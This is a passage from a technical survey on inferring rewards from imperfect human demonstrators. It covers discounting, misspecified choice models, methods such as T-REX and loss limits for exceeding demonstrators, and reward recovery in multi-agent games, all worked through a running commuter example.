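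People may not have a single discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of about 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and perfect maximisation, and knows that going home is worth zero, has to conclude that the person doesn't mind buying a membership and not using it.

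Only exponential discounting avoids such reversals. With any other kind, the best policy is unclear, since the same person wants to exercise while at home but not once at the gym. Skalse and Abate show that, in general, such an agent's behaviour doesn't contain enough information to identify the optimal policy, even if the observer's model of the agent is right.

### Small errors and average errors

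Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first theorem is negative. When actions are continuous, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the observer's squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. If the action is a steering angle, for example, such a change barely affects the policy as a whole but greatly affects the probability of the recorded actions.

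A real person's biases are unlikely to fall exactly on the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a bound on the average error over possible datasets:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/κ) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. It measures how badly one distribution predicts another. The constant κ comes from assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this assumption fails.

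They also bound the divergence when the demonstrator has false beliefs about the dynamics or a different discount factor, but these bounds are loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 8, whereas predicting an even split for the 75/25 driver gives a divergence of only 0.13.

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the reward error grew no faster than the divergence. The simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the demonstrator.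 As they gradually changed the observer's model from a near-optimal player to this policy, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate.

These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues assume that the data fit only one reward, which rules out the shaping that can turn a small error in γ into a large one. In each experiment, the observer had to infer a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely determine a unique reward, and that two rewards with similar parameters can favour very different policies. The experiments suggest that improving the model helps when the observer already knows most of the reward's structure.

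In earlier experiments, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) simulated demonstrators with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed the softmax rule. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away, and the softmax observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

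### Calibrating on tasks with a known reward

One reply is to measure a person's errors where the observer already knows what the person wants. Suppose two roads are identical except that one has a toll of 1, and the driver takes the free one on 88% of trips. The log of the odds is about 2, so β = 2, and the inferred gap between the roads on the commute is 0.55 instead of 1.10. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that used known rewards this way to estimate β or a person's beliefs about the dynamics. One estimated people's driving skill using the fact that nobody wants to hit an obstacle. According to Hong and colleagues, learning a demonstrator's false beliefs has made inferred rewards more accurate.

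Calibration assumes that the driver wants to avoid the toll and has no other reason to prefer either road. It also assumes that the driver is equally careful on the commute.

### Learning biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the whole planner instead of a single parameter. They trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's policy from a map and a reward, then adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the observed behaviour. The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grids. Some were optimal and some were short-sighted, while others discounted future rewards hyperbolically or misjudged probabilities. Each kind also had a noisy version that followed the softmax rule.

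In one version of the method, the network first learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. In another, without known rewards, the researchers trained it to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then had it learn the planner and the rewards together. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal policy for the inferred reward would earn. Each column is an average over six kinds of demonstrator.

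| What the observer assumes or learns | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choice | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes softmax choice | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns both, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learns both, with no such start | 3% | 3% |
| Assumes optimal choice, with an exact planner | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a demonstrator's biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. This holds for the demonstrators without noise, but with the noisy ones the exact planner did far worse than the learned planners because it treated random errors as deliberate choices.

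The version that learned both from scratch was the best at predicting behaviour, but the reward it recovered was almost useless, which is the problem Christiano described. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal.

To work, the method had to assume either that demonstrators are close to optimal or that the observer knows what they want in some tasks. Both versions also assume that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. None of these assumptions comes from the behaviour itself. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If the observer wrongly attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

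### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues' method, Supervised Reward Inference, doesn't use a planner. It is trained on tasks for which the researchers have both examples of behaviour and the correct rewards. One network condenses the behaviour into a short summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. The demonstrator doesn't have to be trying to do the task well, or at all, so a gesture towards an object could be enough.

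With enough data, the method provably becomes as accurate as people's behaviour allows, provided they behave the same way in training and in use. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, it came close to the highest possible score. On simulated robot tasks, such as reaching for an object or picking it up and placing it elsewhere, it could infer rewards even from very poor demonstrations.

Here the training labels contain the assumptions about what people want. If every driver in the training data took the long road by mistake, the method will also treat a new driver who takes it to run an errand as mistaken. If half of them had errands, its prediction will be a compromise between the two kinds of driver. Researchers can easily supply the labels when the task is to move a robot's hand to a target they chose. To label decisions like those in Christiano's example of designing a city, someone would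 first have to know what the people who made them really wanted.

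## Building a policy better than the demonstrator's

To do better than a demonstrator, an observer has to keep the demonstrator's preferences and discard the errors. In the softmax choice rule, the Q-values represent the preferences, and β represents how reliably the demonstrator acts on them. The observer fits both to the record, then keeps the Q-values and sets β to infinity, which gives all the probability to the best action. For the driver, that means taking the short road every day.

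If the observer has ranked the actions correctly and the demonstrator's randomness is error, moving probability from worse actions to better ones always improves the policy. But in the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, the randomness comes from payoffs that the observer can't see.

### Errors or private information

Suppose β = 1 and the long road is worth zero, so the short road is worth 1.10. If the driver takes the long road by mistake, the average value of a trip is 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.82. If the driver has hidden reasons for taking it, the average also includes whatever makes the long road worthwhile on those mornings, and the log-sum formula gives ln(exp(1.10) + exp(0)) = ln 4, or 1.39.

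| Why the driver's choices vary | Value of the driver's own choices | Value of always taking the short road |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Hidden reasons | 1.39 | 1.10 |

The differences are the gain of 0.27 and the loss of 0.29 from the first section. If each account fits some of the mornings, the advice helps overall only if errors explain at least slightly more than half of them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a learning agent also has reason to randomise because it doesn't yet know its environment. A driver new to a town might take the long road to find out how long it takes. An observer who knows both roads can tell the driver to stop experimenting, but would be wrong to treat the experiments as evidence of the driver's preferences.

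The trips fit all these accounts equally well, so the observer needs other evidence. The observer could ask the driver to choose twice on the same morning. If the variation is independent error, the two answers will differ 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), whereas if errands explain it, the answers will always agree. People may repeat an answer because they remember giving it, so agreement would prove little, but frequent disagreement would be good evidence of error.

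### A sampler that outdid its demonstrator

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the approach on demonstrators whose randomness was error. Their observer starts with a prior over reward functions and a prior over policies for each reward function. A reward function and a value of β together determine a softmax policy, so the second prior reduces to a prior over β. In the experiments, they used a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for the reward probability in each state and an exponential prior with a mean of 1 for β.

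The observer then draws samples from the posterior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Draw a new reward function and a new β from the priors.
2. Solve the decision problem for that reward and compute the softmax policy.
3. Compute how probable this policy makes the recorded actions.
4. If the record is more probable than under the current sample, move to the new one. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and stay put if the move fails.

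Suppose the record has 75 short-road trips out of 100 and the current sample predicts 75%. A new sample that predicts 72% makes the record 0.80 times as probable, so the observer accepts it 80% of the time. If the new sample predicts 60%, the observer accepts it less than 1% of the time. The accepted samples cluster around β × (c − 0.3L) = 1.10, so they recommend the short road whatever the value of β.

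Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also tried a second sampler, which estimates the rewards the demonstrator received at each step as well as the reward function. They ran both samplers on two kinds of randomly generated problem. In the first, each of four actions led at random to about a quarter of the states. The second was a maze in which 30% of moves sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. For each of 100 problems, a softmax agent provided a single trajectory, and every method estimated a reward function from it and then computed the best policy for that function. The score was this policy's loss relative to the truly optimal policy, summed over all states.

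The first sampler's policies lost significantly less than the demonstrator did, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The advantage grew with longer trajectories and did not depend on the number of states. The second sampler's losses fell between those of the first sampler and the demonstrator, and its results were less consistent. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also tried policies that kept some randomness. These generally did worse, as expected if the gain comes from removing randomness.

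None of the three older methods in the comparison improved on the demonstrator on average. The linear-programming method from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the observed policy is already optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method started from the linear-programming solution and improved on it only slightly. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attribute this to the method's restrictive prior. They also criticise its likelihood, which they read as leaving out the softmax denominator.

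These demonstrators followed exactly the choice rule that the samplers assumed, in environments whose dynamics the samplers knew. The experiment therefore shows that an observer who knows what form the errors take can remove them. It doesn't test what happens when the observer is wrong about that, as with the driver who underestimated the jam rate. (The tic-tac-toe learners described earlier also outdid their demonstrator, but probably because of their features.)

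### A guarantee against doing worse

The third older method came from Syed and Schapire (2007), who treated the problem as a game. The observer picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the reward weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstrator's. The observer looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. According to Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, it was the only method they knew of with a one-sided guarantee, which limits how much worse than the demonstrator's the policy can be but not how much better. They add that nobody knew of conditions that would guarantee a significant improvement.

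The driver example shows why improvement can be hard to get. A policy that takes the short road with probability p earns more than the driver by

(p − 0.75) × (c − 0.3L)

Suppose the observer knows only that jams and the long road are both unpleasant. The opponent can then make the difference negative by picking a large L if p is above 0.75, or a large c if p is below 0.75. The only safe choice is p = 0.75, which is what the driver already does. The method can improve on mistakes that are bad under any weights. If the driver sometimes missed a turning and ended up with both a jam and a long detour, avoiding that would help whatever the values of L and c.

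In experiments by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, the method stayed close to the demonstrator's performance but never exceeded it. They suggest that planning for the worst case made its policies too conservative. The method was much more robust than the other two older methods, which often did significantly worse than the demonstrator.

### Learning from rankings

An agent that can see the true reward doesn't need to guess which of the demonstrator's actions were errors. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an agent that starts with guidance from a flawed expert and relies on its own experience once that looks more promising. It received up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement-learning agent without such guidance. The observer of a commuter never sees the reward, but someone may be able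 to say which of two trips was better.

T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns a reward function from such comparisons. It assumes that the probability of ranking trajectory j above trajectory i is

exp(rⱼ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)]

where r is a trajectory's total reward. This is the softmax rule again, applied to judgements of finished trips. These judgements can reveal what choices at the fork could not. Suppose the driver ranks a clear run on the short road above the long road in 88% of comparisons, and the long road above a jam in 73%. The log odds are about 2 and 1, so c = 2 and L = 3. The observer can now plan for any jam rate. If the driver always gave the same ranking, the observer would learn only that L is greater than c, and wouldn't know whether a 30% risk of a jam was worth taking.

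A reward function learned this way may also assign high values to behaviour that is better than anything in the record. If demonstrations show a robot walking 10, 20 and 30 metres, and the rankings improve with distance, the learned reward may favour walking 100 metres. Kim and colleagues note that the papers on ranked demonstrations give a sufficient condition for such extrapolation to succeed. A simple condition of this kind follows from the size of the errors in the reward. If the learned reward is wrong by at most e at each step, it misjudges any policy's discounted total by at most e/(1 − γ). The best policy for the learned reward then beats the demonstrator if

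demonstrator's suboptimality > 2e / (1 − γ)

The factor of 2 arises because the observer may overrate its own policy and underrate the truly best one. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the demonstrator must fall more than 0.2 short of the best policy, so a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one. The difficulty is that the error must be small in every state that either policy visits, including states that appear in no demonstration.

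D-REX (2020), from Brown, Goo and Niekum, does not need the human judge. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. This assumption is correct for the driver with L = 3 and c = 2, because replacing the 75/25 split with an even one raises the average cost from 1.175 to 1.45. But for the driver who thought that jams were rare (L = 10 and c = 2.1), D-REX would rank the policies in the wrong order, because an even split would cut the average cost from 2.78 to 2.55.

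Even correct rankings can mislead if some comparisons are missing. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions, where only the first has any value. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two nearly always take the second, and a fourth always takes the third. The observer learns, correctly, that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the fourth. Since two comparisons favour the second action and one favours the first, T-REX assigns all the reward to the second. The observer could correct this by also comparing the first demonstrator with the second and third.

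### What a majority can correct

When there are many demonstrators, an observer may be able to correct their errors without any rankings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games between players below a certain rating. They gave the networks neither the rules nor any ratings. Networks trained only on games between players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at a rating of about 1500.

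The researchers got this result by lowering the temperature at which the network picks its moves. At a temperature of 1, the network picks each move with the probability it predicts for the players. At lower temperatures, it favours the most likely moves more strongly. A temperature of 0.5 turns the driver's odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1, just as doubling β would. Close to zero, the network nearly always plays the most likely move.

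Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature is necessary in their setting. A perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 earns the average of its demonstrators' rewards, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's reward. Always choosing the most common action works like a vote among the demonstrators. Suppose 30% of players find the best move and the other 70% divide evenly among ten mistakes. The best move wins the vote, although most players miss it. But if 40% of players make the same mistake, the network will make it every time.

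Shared errors may explain why a third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In support, they found that the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. They didn't directly measure whether the stronger players' remaining mistakes were shared.

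Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of that gain came from a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a network can find ideas beyond those of human experts.

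A vote can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Suppose three drivers pass the same three forks. At each fork a shortcut is worth 1 and the main road is worth 0, and each driver knows a different one of the three shortcuts. If the drivers choose at random at the forks they don't know, two thirds of the choices at each fork are for the shortcut, so the majority vote is for the shortcut at every fork. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. But drivers who don't know a shortcut are more likely to stay on the main road. If they always do, only a third of the choices are for the shortcut, and the vote goes against it at every fork. Fitting one softmax demonstrator to the combined record gives the same wrong answer.

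### Limits on what each demonstrator loses

Kim and colleagues designed a method that can handle such specialists. As the first section mentioned, their observer has an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss and keeps only the rewards that respect every limit. For demonstrator k, a reward function r has to satisfy

best possible reward under r − demonstrator k's reward under r ≤ εₖ

The best possible reward is a maximum over all policies, so checking this directly could require an enormous number of comparisons. Kim and colleagues instead introduce an unknown value v(s) for each state and require

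v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action. Any v that satisfies this is at least as large as the optimal value, so the observer can use v in place of the maximum. All the conditions are then linear in r and v, and a standard solver can handle them. Another demonstrator adds another condition, which can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. It shrinks the set only if some reward still in it would make the new demonstrator lose more than the limit allows.

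Many rewards usually remain, including useless ones such as a constant reward. Kim and colleagues pick the one that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline policy known to be worse.

In the three-fork example, suppose that the rewards for the six roads can't be negative and must add up to 3. Each driver misses two shortcuts, so the limit on each driver's loss is 2. The baseline is a stranger who always takes the main road. The drivers differ from the stranger only in sometimes taking shortcuts, so their advantage is largest when the shortcuts have all the reward:

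x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 3

The driver who knows only the first shortcut loses x₂ + x₃, which can't exceed 2, and the sums of the other two pairs have the same limit. The three values can add up to 3 only if each pair adds up to exactly 2, so each shortcut must be worth 1. The observer has recovered the true rewards, even though at each fork most drivers chose wrongly.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest using a random policy when there is no natural baseline. Here, that would reverse the answer. A random policy takes each shortcut half the time, while the drivers take each one only a third of the time, so the drivers would look best against it if the main road had all the reward.

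### When the true answer is recoverable

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how close the remaining rewards are to the right ones. Both assume that the limits are not too low, so that they don't rule out the truth. The theorems measure how much the truly optimal policy would lose under the worst reward that remains. The first applies when some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost optimally:

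largest loss ≤ distance from optimal behaviour + average limit for the mixture

The distance adds up the differences in how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. In a one-step problem with two actions, a demonstrator who takes the best action 95% of the time is at a distance of 0.1. If the limit on that demonstrator's loss is 0.05, the bound is 0.15.

The second theorem doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. It requires the demonstrators to rule out all the seriously wrong rewards between them. Take a wrong reward under which the truly optimal policy loses more than δ. The theorem asks for a demonstrator k and a correct reward for which two things are true. Under the correct reward, k's loss must be within δ of its limit. And changing from the correct reward to the wrong one must increase the optimal policy's advantage over k. Then

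k's loss under the wrong reward > δ + (εₖ − δ) = εₖ

so the wrong reward breaks k's limit. If this works for every such wrong reward, none of them remains in the set. The limits must therefore be fairly tight, since a limit far above a demonstrator's real loss would exclude little. The observer can't check the condition in advance because it depends on the optimal policy, which is what the observer is trying to find.

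Kim and colleagues compared their method with a maximum entropy model on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. The demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know about. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, which no other demonstrator knew. The table shows the truly optimal policy's apparent loss under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

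| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows more than the last | Limits on losses | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Limits on losses | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved with more specialists in the second test because each additional one ignored 19 of the 20 portals, and the model fitted this as a preference. The new method needed only one limit, 0.1, for all the demonstrators.

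A reward that was the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, because every policy would be optimal under it. A low score therefore shows that the best policy is close to optimal under the inferred reward, but not that planning with that reward would find it. The environment was also deterministic.

A second experiment used arithmetic problems that a language model solves by calling five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score answers, then checked how often it preferred a perfect answer to one that was at most slightly wrong. With their method, it preferred the perfect answer 70.2% of the time on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. With maximum entropy, it did so 32.3% of the time, which is worse than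 guessing. They didn't then train a model to produce answers.

Somebody still has to supply the limits. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. An observer who doesn't know the reward may have no way to measure that performance.

### Estimating who is skilled

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the demonstrators' skill from the data. They assume that every demonstrator's record mixes steps from the same two policies, one optimal and one worse, and that only the proportions differ. A demonstrator's skill is the share of steps that come from the optimal policy.

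Under this assumption, knowing who took a step helps show whether it was good. Suppose two demonstrators provide equal amounts of data and have skills of 0.9 and 0.1. If a step occurs only under the optimal policy, it comes from the first demonstrator nine times out of ten. Pan and colleagues train a classifier to predict who took each step, and convert its predictions into a probability that the step was optimal. The conversion requires the demonstrators' skills, which are initially unknown, so the method starts with random guesses. It computes the probability for every step, re-estimates each skill as the share of that demonstrator's steps with a probability above 0.5, and repeats. If the estimated skills are almost equal, it starts again with new guesses.

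The classifier alone doesn't identify which of the two policies is better, because calling every good step bad and replacing each skill of 0.9 with 0.1 would fit the data just as well. This is a smaller version of the reversed preferences problem in the previous section, but here a few expert judgements are enough to resolve it. Pan and colleagues used expert judgements of five steps and found that using one worked about as well.

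The method then trains a new policy in the environment, using the scores as a reward. It updates the scores during training because the new policy reaches situations that the demonstrations don't cover. This training requires access to the environment, so an observer who has only a log can't do it.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated bodies that learn to run, walk or swim. They built six demonstrators by mixing steps from an early and a final version of a trained agent. The next table compares average scores. The best demonstrator's score is a weighted average of the two versions' scores, calculated the same way as the average for the data.

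| Skills and task | Average of the data | Best demonstrator | Best rival method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9, Ant | 4,016 | 6,216 | 1,744 | 6,085 |
| 0.1 to 0.9, HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 14,756 | 4,336 | 8,751 |
| 0.1 to 0.9, Swimmer | 191 | 310 | 116 | 305 |
| 0.1 to 0.9, Walker2d | 3,097 | 5,130 | 1,187 | 3,959 |
| 0.05 to 0.15, Ant | 1,816 | 2,091 | 1,473 | 5,932 |
| 0.05 to 0.15, HalfCheetah | 5,222 | 5,818 | 3,976 | 7,335 |
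| 0.05 to 0.15, Swimmer | 71 | 86 | 49 | 195 |
| 0.05 to 0.15, Walker2d | 1,063 | 1,317 | 1,140 | 2,962 |

One method, not counted among the rivals, received only the optimal steps and did about as well overall as the new one. The new policy didn't beat the best demonstrator on any task when the demonstrators' skills varied widely, and on HalfCheetah it fell below the average of the data. It did beat the best demonstrator on every task when all of them were poor, but about a tenth of the steps still came from the final version of the agent, which scores 6,766 on the Ant task. The method succeeded by finding these steps among the rest, and its policy never did better than the agent that produced them.

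The method estimated demonstrators' skill accurately when it varied widely, with average errors below 0.004. When all the demonstrators were poor, it overestimated their skill. On Walker2d, for example, it estimated skills of 0.05 to 0.15 as 0.18 to 0.29, though it ranked them correctly. Initially, only 43% of the steps it labelled optimal were optimal, but updating the scores during training raised that share to 92%.

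During training, the method treats a fixed share of the steps as optimal. Pan and colleagues also helped it by setting this share to the demonstrators' true average skill. In the Ant test with poor demonstrators, raising the share from 10% to 20% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. A smaller share did little harm, so an observer who doesn't know the average skill should guess low.

Comparing demonstrators doesn't help identify mistakes that they all make equally often. If skilled and unskilled drivers are equally likely to take the long road out of habit, knowing who took it doesn't help us judge whether it was a good choice.

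## Demonstrators in games

Other drivers cause the jams on the short road, and the observer has so far treated them as part of the environment. This works as long as they don't react to what the driver does. If a second agent has a fixed policy ν, the first agent faces the dynamics

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum is over the second agent's actions b. These are ordinary dynamics, so the methods of the earlier sections apply. An observer who estimates the dynamics from a log doesn't need to know that the second agent exists. The random opponent in the tic-tac-toe experiment was of this kind.

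### When the other agents adapt

With L = 3 and c = 2, a single driver should always take the short road. Suppose a navigation app gives this advice to every driver in town. All of them have the same L and c, 75% of them used the short road before, and each extra percentage point of drivers on it raises the jam rate by two points. If everyone follows the advice, the jam rate reaches 80%, and the expected loss on the short road is 2.4, compared with 2 on the long road. Drivers then switch back until the expected loss is the same on both roads. At that point the jam rate is two thirds and 93% of drivers use the short road. Everyone now loses 2 per trip on average, compared with 1.175 before the advice.

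The observer's estimate of 30% was correct only while drivers behaved as they did in the record. The improved tennis strategies described earlier could have the same problem.

A Markov game is the standard model for such cases. Several agents act at once in each state, and the next state and each agent's reward can depend on all their actions. A policy is a best response if no other policy earns more against the other agents' current policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others', so nobody can gain by changing policy alone. The 93% split is a Nash equilibrium, so an equilibrium can be worse for everyone than what they were doing before.

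### What mixed play reveals

Suppose a driver parks in town every day and either pays a fee p or doesn't. A warden checks on 25% of days and fines the driver F if the fee is unpaid. The driver pays on 60% of days. In a Nash equilibrium, a player mixes two actions only if both are equally good against the other player's policy, so p = 0.25F and the fine is four times the fee.

In general terms, the row player chooses up (pay) or down (don't pay), the column player chooses left (check) or right (don't check), and R is the row player's reward:

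0.25 × [R(up, left) − R(down, left)] = 0.75 × [R(down, right) − R(up, right)]

The row player therefore gains three times as much from "up" against "left" as it loses from "up" against "right". Paying saves F − p = 3p on a day with a check and wastes p on a day without one.

The driver's 60% payment rate is evidence about the warden's preferences and does not appear in this equation. The warden must also be indifferent between checking and not checking. If catching a non-payer is worth g to the warden and a check costs k, then 0.4g = k, so a catch is worth 2.5 times the cost of a check. If the town doubled the fine, the driver would still pay on 60% of days in equilibrium, and the warden would check half as often.

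An observer who applied the single-agent softmax rule to the driver with β = 1 would infer that paying is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, but in the Nash equilibrium the two options are equally good. Which interpretation is right depends on how people actually play. A Nash equilibrium requires a server to have an equal chance of winning the point with each serve they use, and the professional servers in the tennis study mostly failed that test.

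### Pure equilibria and the feasible reward set

If players never mix their actions, their behaviour yields only inequalities. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. Suppose both always hunt the stag. The observer learns that each hunter does at least as well with the stag as with the hare when the other hunts the stag. How either would do if the other hunted the hare remains completely open. The feasible reward set, which here contains all rewards that make the observed policies a Nash equilibrium, therefore includes very different games:

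| First hunter, second hunter | Original game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the original game, both hunters hunting the hare is also an equilibrium. In the first alternative, the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. In the second, unlike in the original game, one hunter can hunt the stag and the other the hare in equilibrium.

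Equilibria of the same game can differ in value, unlike a single agent's optimal policies, which all have the same value. In the original game, one equilibrium gives each player 3 and the other gives each player 1, so an observer who knew every payoff would still not know which equilibrium to expect. Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter feasible set that keeps only rewards for which every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium. This would rule out both alternatives, but the observer usually sees only one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general.

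Games also need more data. With uniform sampling from a generative model, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples grows with the number of joint actions. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and six such agents have 15,625.

### Players who follow the softmax rule

If both players follow the softmax choice rule, their own frequencies become informative again. Each player's action probabilities then depend on the average payoff of each action against the other's actual play:

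ln [π(up) / π(down)] = β Σ ν(b) [R(up, b) − R(down, b)]

When this holds for both players at once, their policies form a quantal response equilibrium. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player also gets a bonus for the entropy of its policy. For the parking driver with β = 1, the equation gives 0.25F − p = 0.41. As β goes to infinity, the equation reduces to the Nash condition p = 0.25F.

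Freihaut and Ramponi apply this to the original stag hunt, where one hunter chooses the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. These figures fit inverse temperatures of 0.5 and 1. Suppose the observer knows both values and knows that the hunters share the same payoffs. Let x be a hunter's gain from choosing the stag when the other does too, and y the loss from choosing it when the other hunts the hare. The two hunters' log odds, divided by their values of β, give

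0.89x − 0.11y = 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = 2.09

Apart from rounding, the solution is x = 3 and y = 1, which rules out both alternatives in the table. The observer gets two different equations because each hunter faces a different partner, much as the commuter example gave two equations from two jam rates. The absolute level of the payoffs remains unknown.

The entropy bonus doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium in every game, though Freihaut and Ramponi present it as a way to do so. It does in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in this stag hunt with these values of β. If both hunters had β = 5, there would be one equilibrium in which they almost always hunted the stag and another in which they did so less than 1% of the time. The two equations above hold in any such equilibrium, so the inference still works, but the observer could not predict which equilibrium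 the hunters would reach in a new situation.

The observer learns only an action's payoff averaged over the other player's actions. Finding the payoff against each of those actions takes further assumptions, such as a reward that is the sum of one term for each player's action. A parking fine breaks that assumption because a driver is fined only if they haven't paid and an inspector checks. Payoffs against rare actions are especially hard to estimate. In Freihaut and Ramponi's bound, halving the probability of the rarest action multiplies the number of samples by 16.

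### Recovering payoffs in competitive games

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices are evidence about the same payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use this to work out when the payoffs are identifiable. They assume softmax players with a known β and a payoff that is a weighted sum of d known features:

Q(a, b) = φ(a, b) · θ

If the players have m and n actions, comparing each action with a baseline action gives m − 1 linear equations from the first player and n − 1 from the second. The d weights in θ are identifiable if and only if d of these m + n − 2 equations are independent. If one player has four actions and the other has six, the game has 24 payoffs but only eight equations. The observer therefore can't recover an arbitrary table of payoffs, but may recover up to eight weights.

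In a Markov game, the same equations give Q-values, which include the value of later states. Liao and colleagues recover the rewards by working backwards from the last time step:

1. Estimate each player's action probabilities in every state from the record.
2. Find all the weights that satisfy the softmax equations to within a tolerance.
3. Compute the soft value of each state from the resulting Q-values.
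4. Estimate the expected value of the next state by regression on the recorded transitions.
5. Subtract that value, discounted, from the Q-values to get the rewards.

The reward at a step is identifiable only if that step and every later one have enough independent equations, because ambiguity in later values makes earlier rewards ambiguous too. When there are too few equations, the algorithm returns a set of rewards. Liao and colleagues prove that the error in this set shrinks with one over the square root of the number of recorded games, provided every state occurs often enough. A second version of the algorithm shares information between states by fitting a parametric policy. It doesn't need every state to be common, but it guarantees accuracy only on average over the states the players visit.

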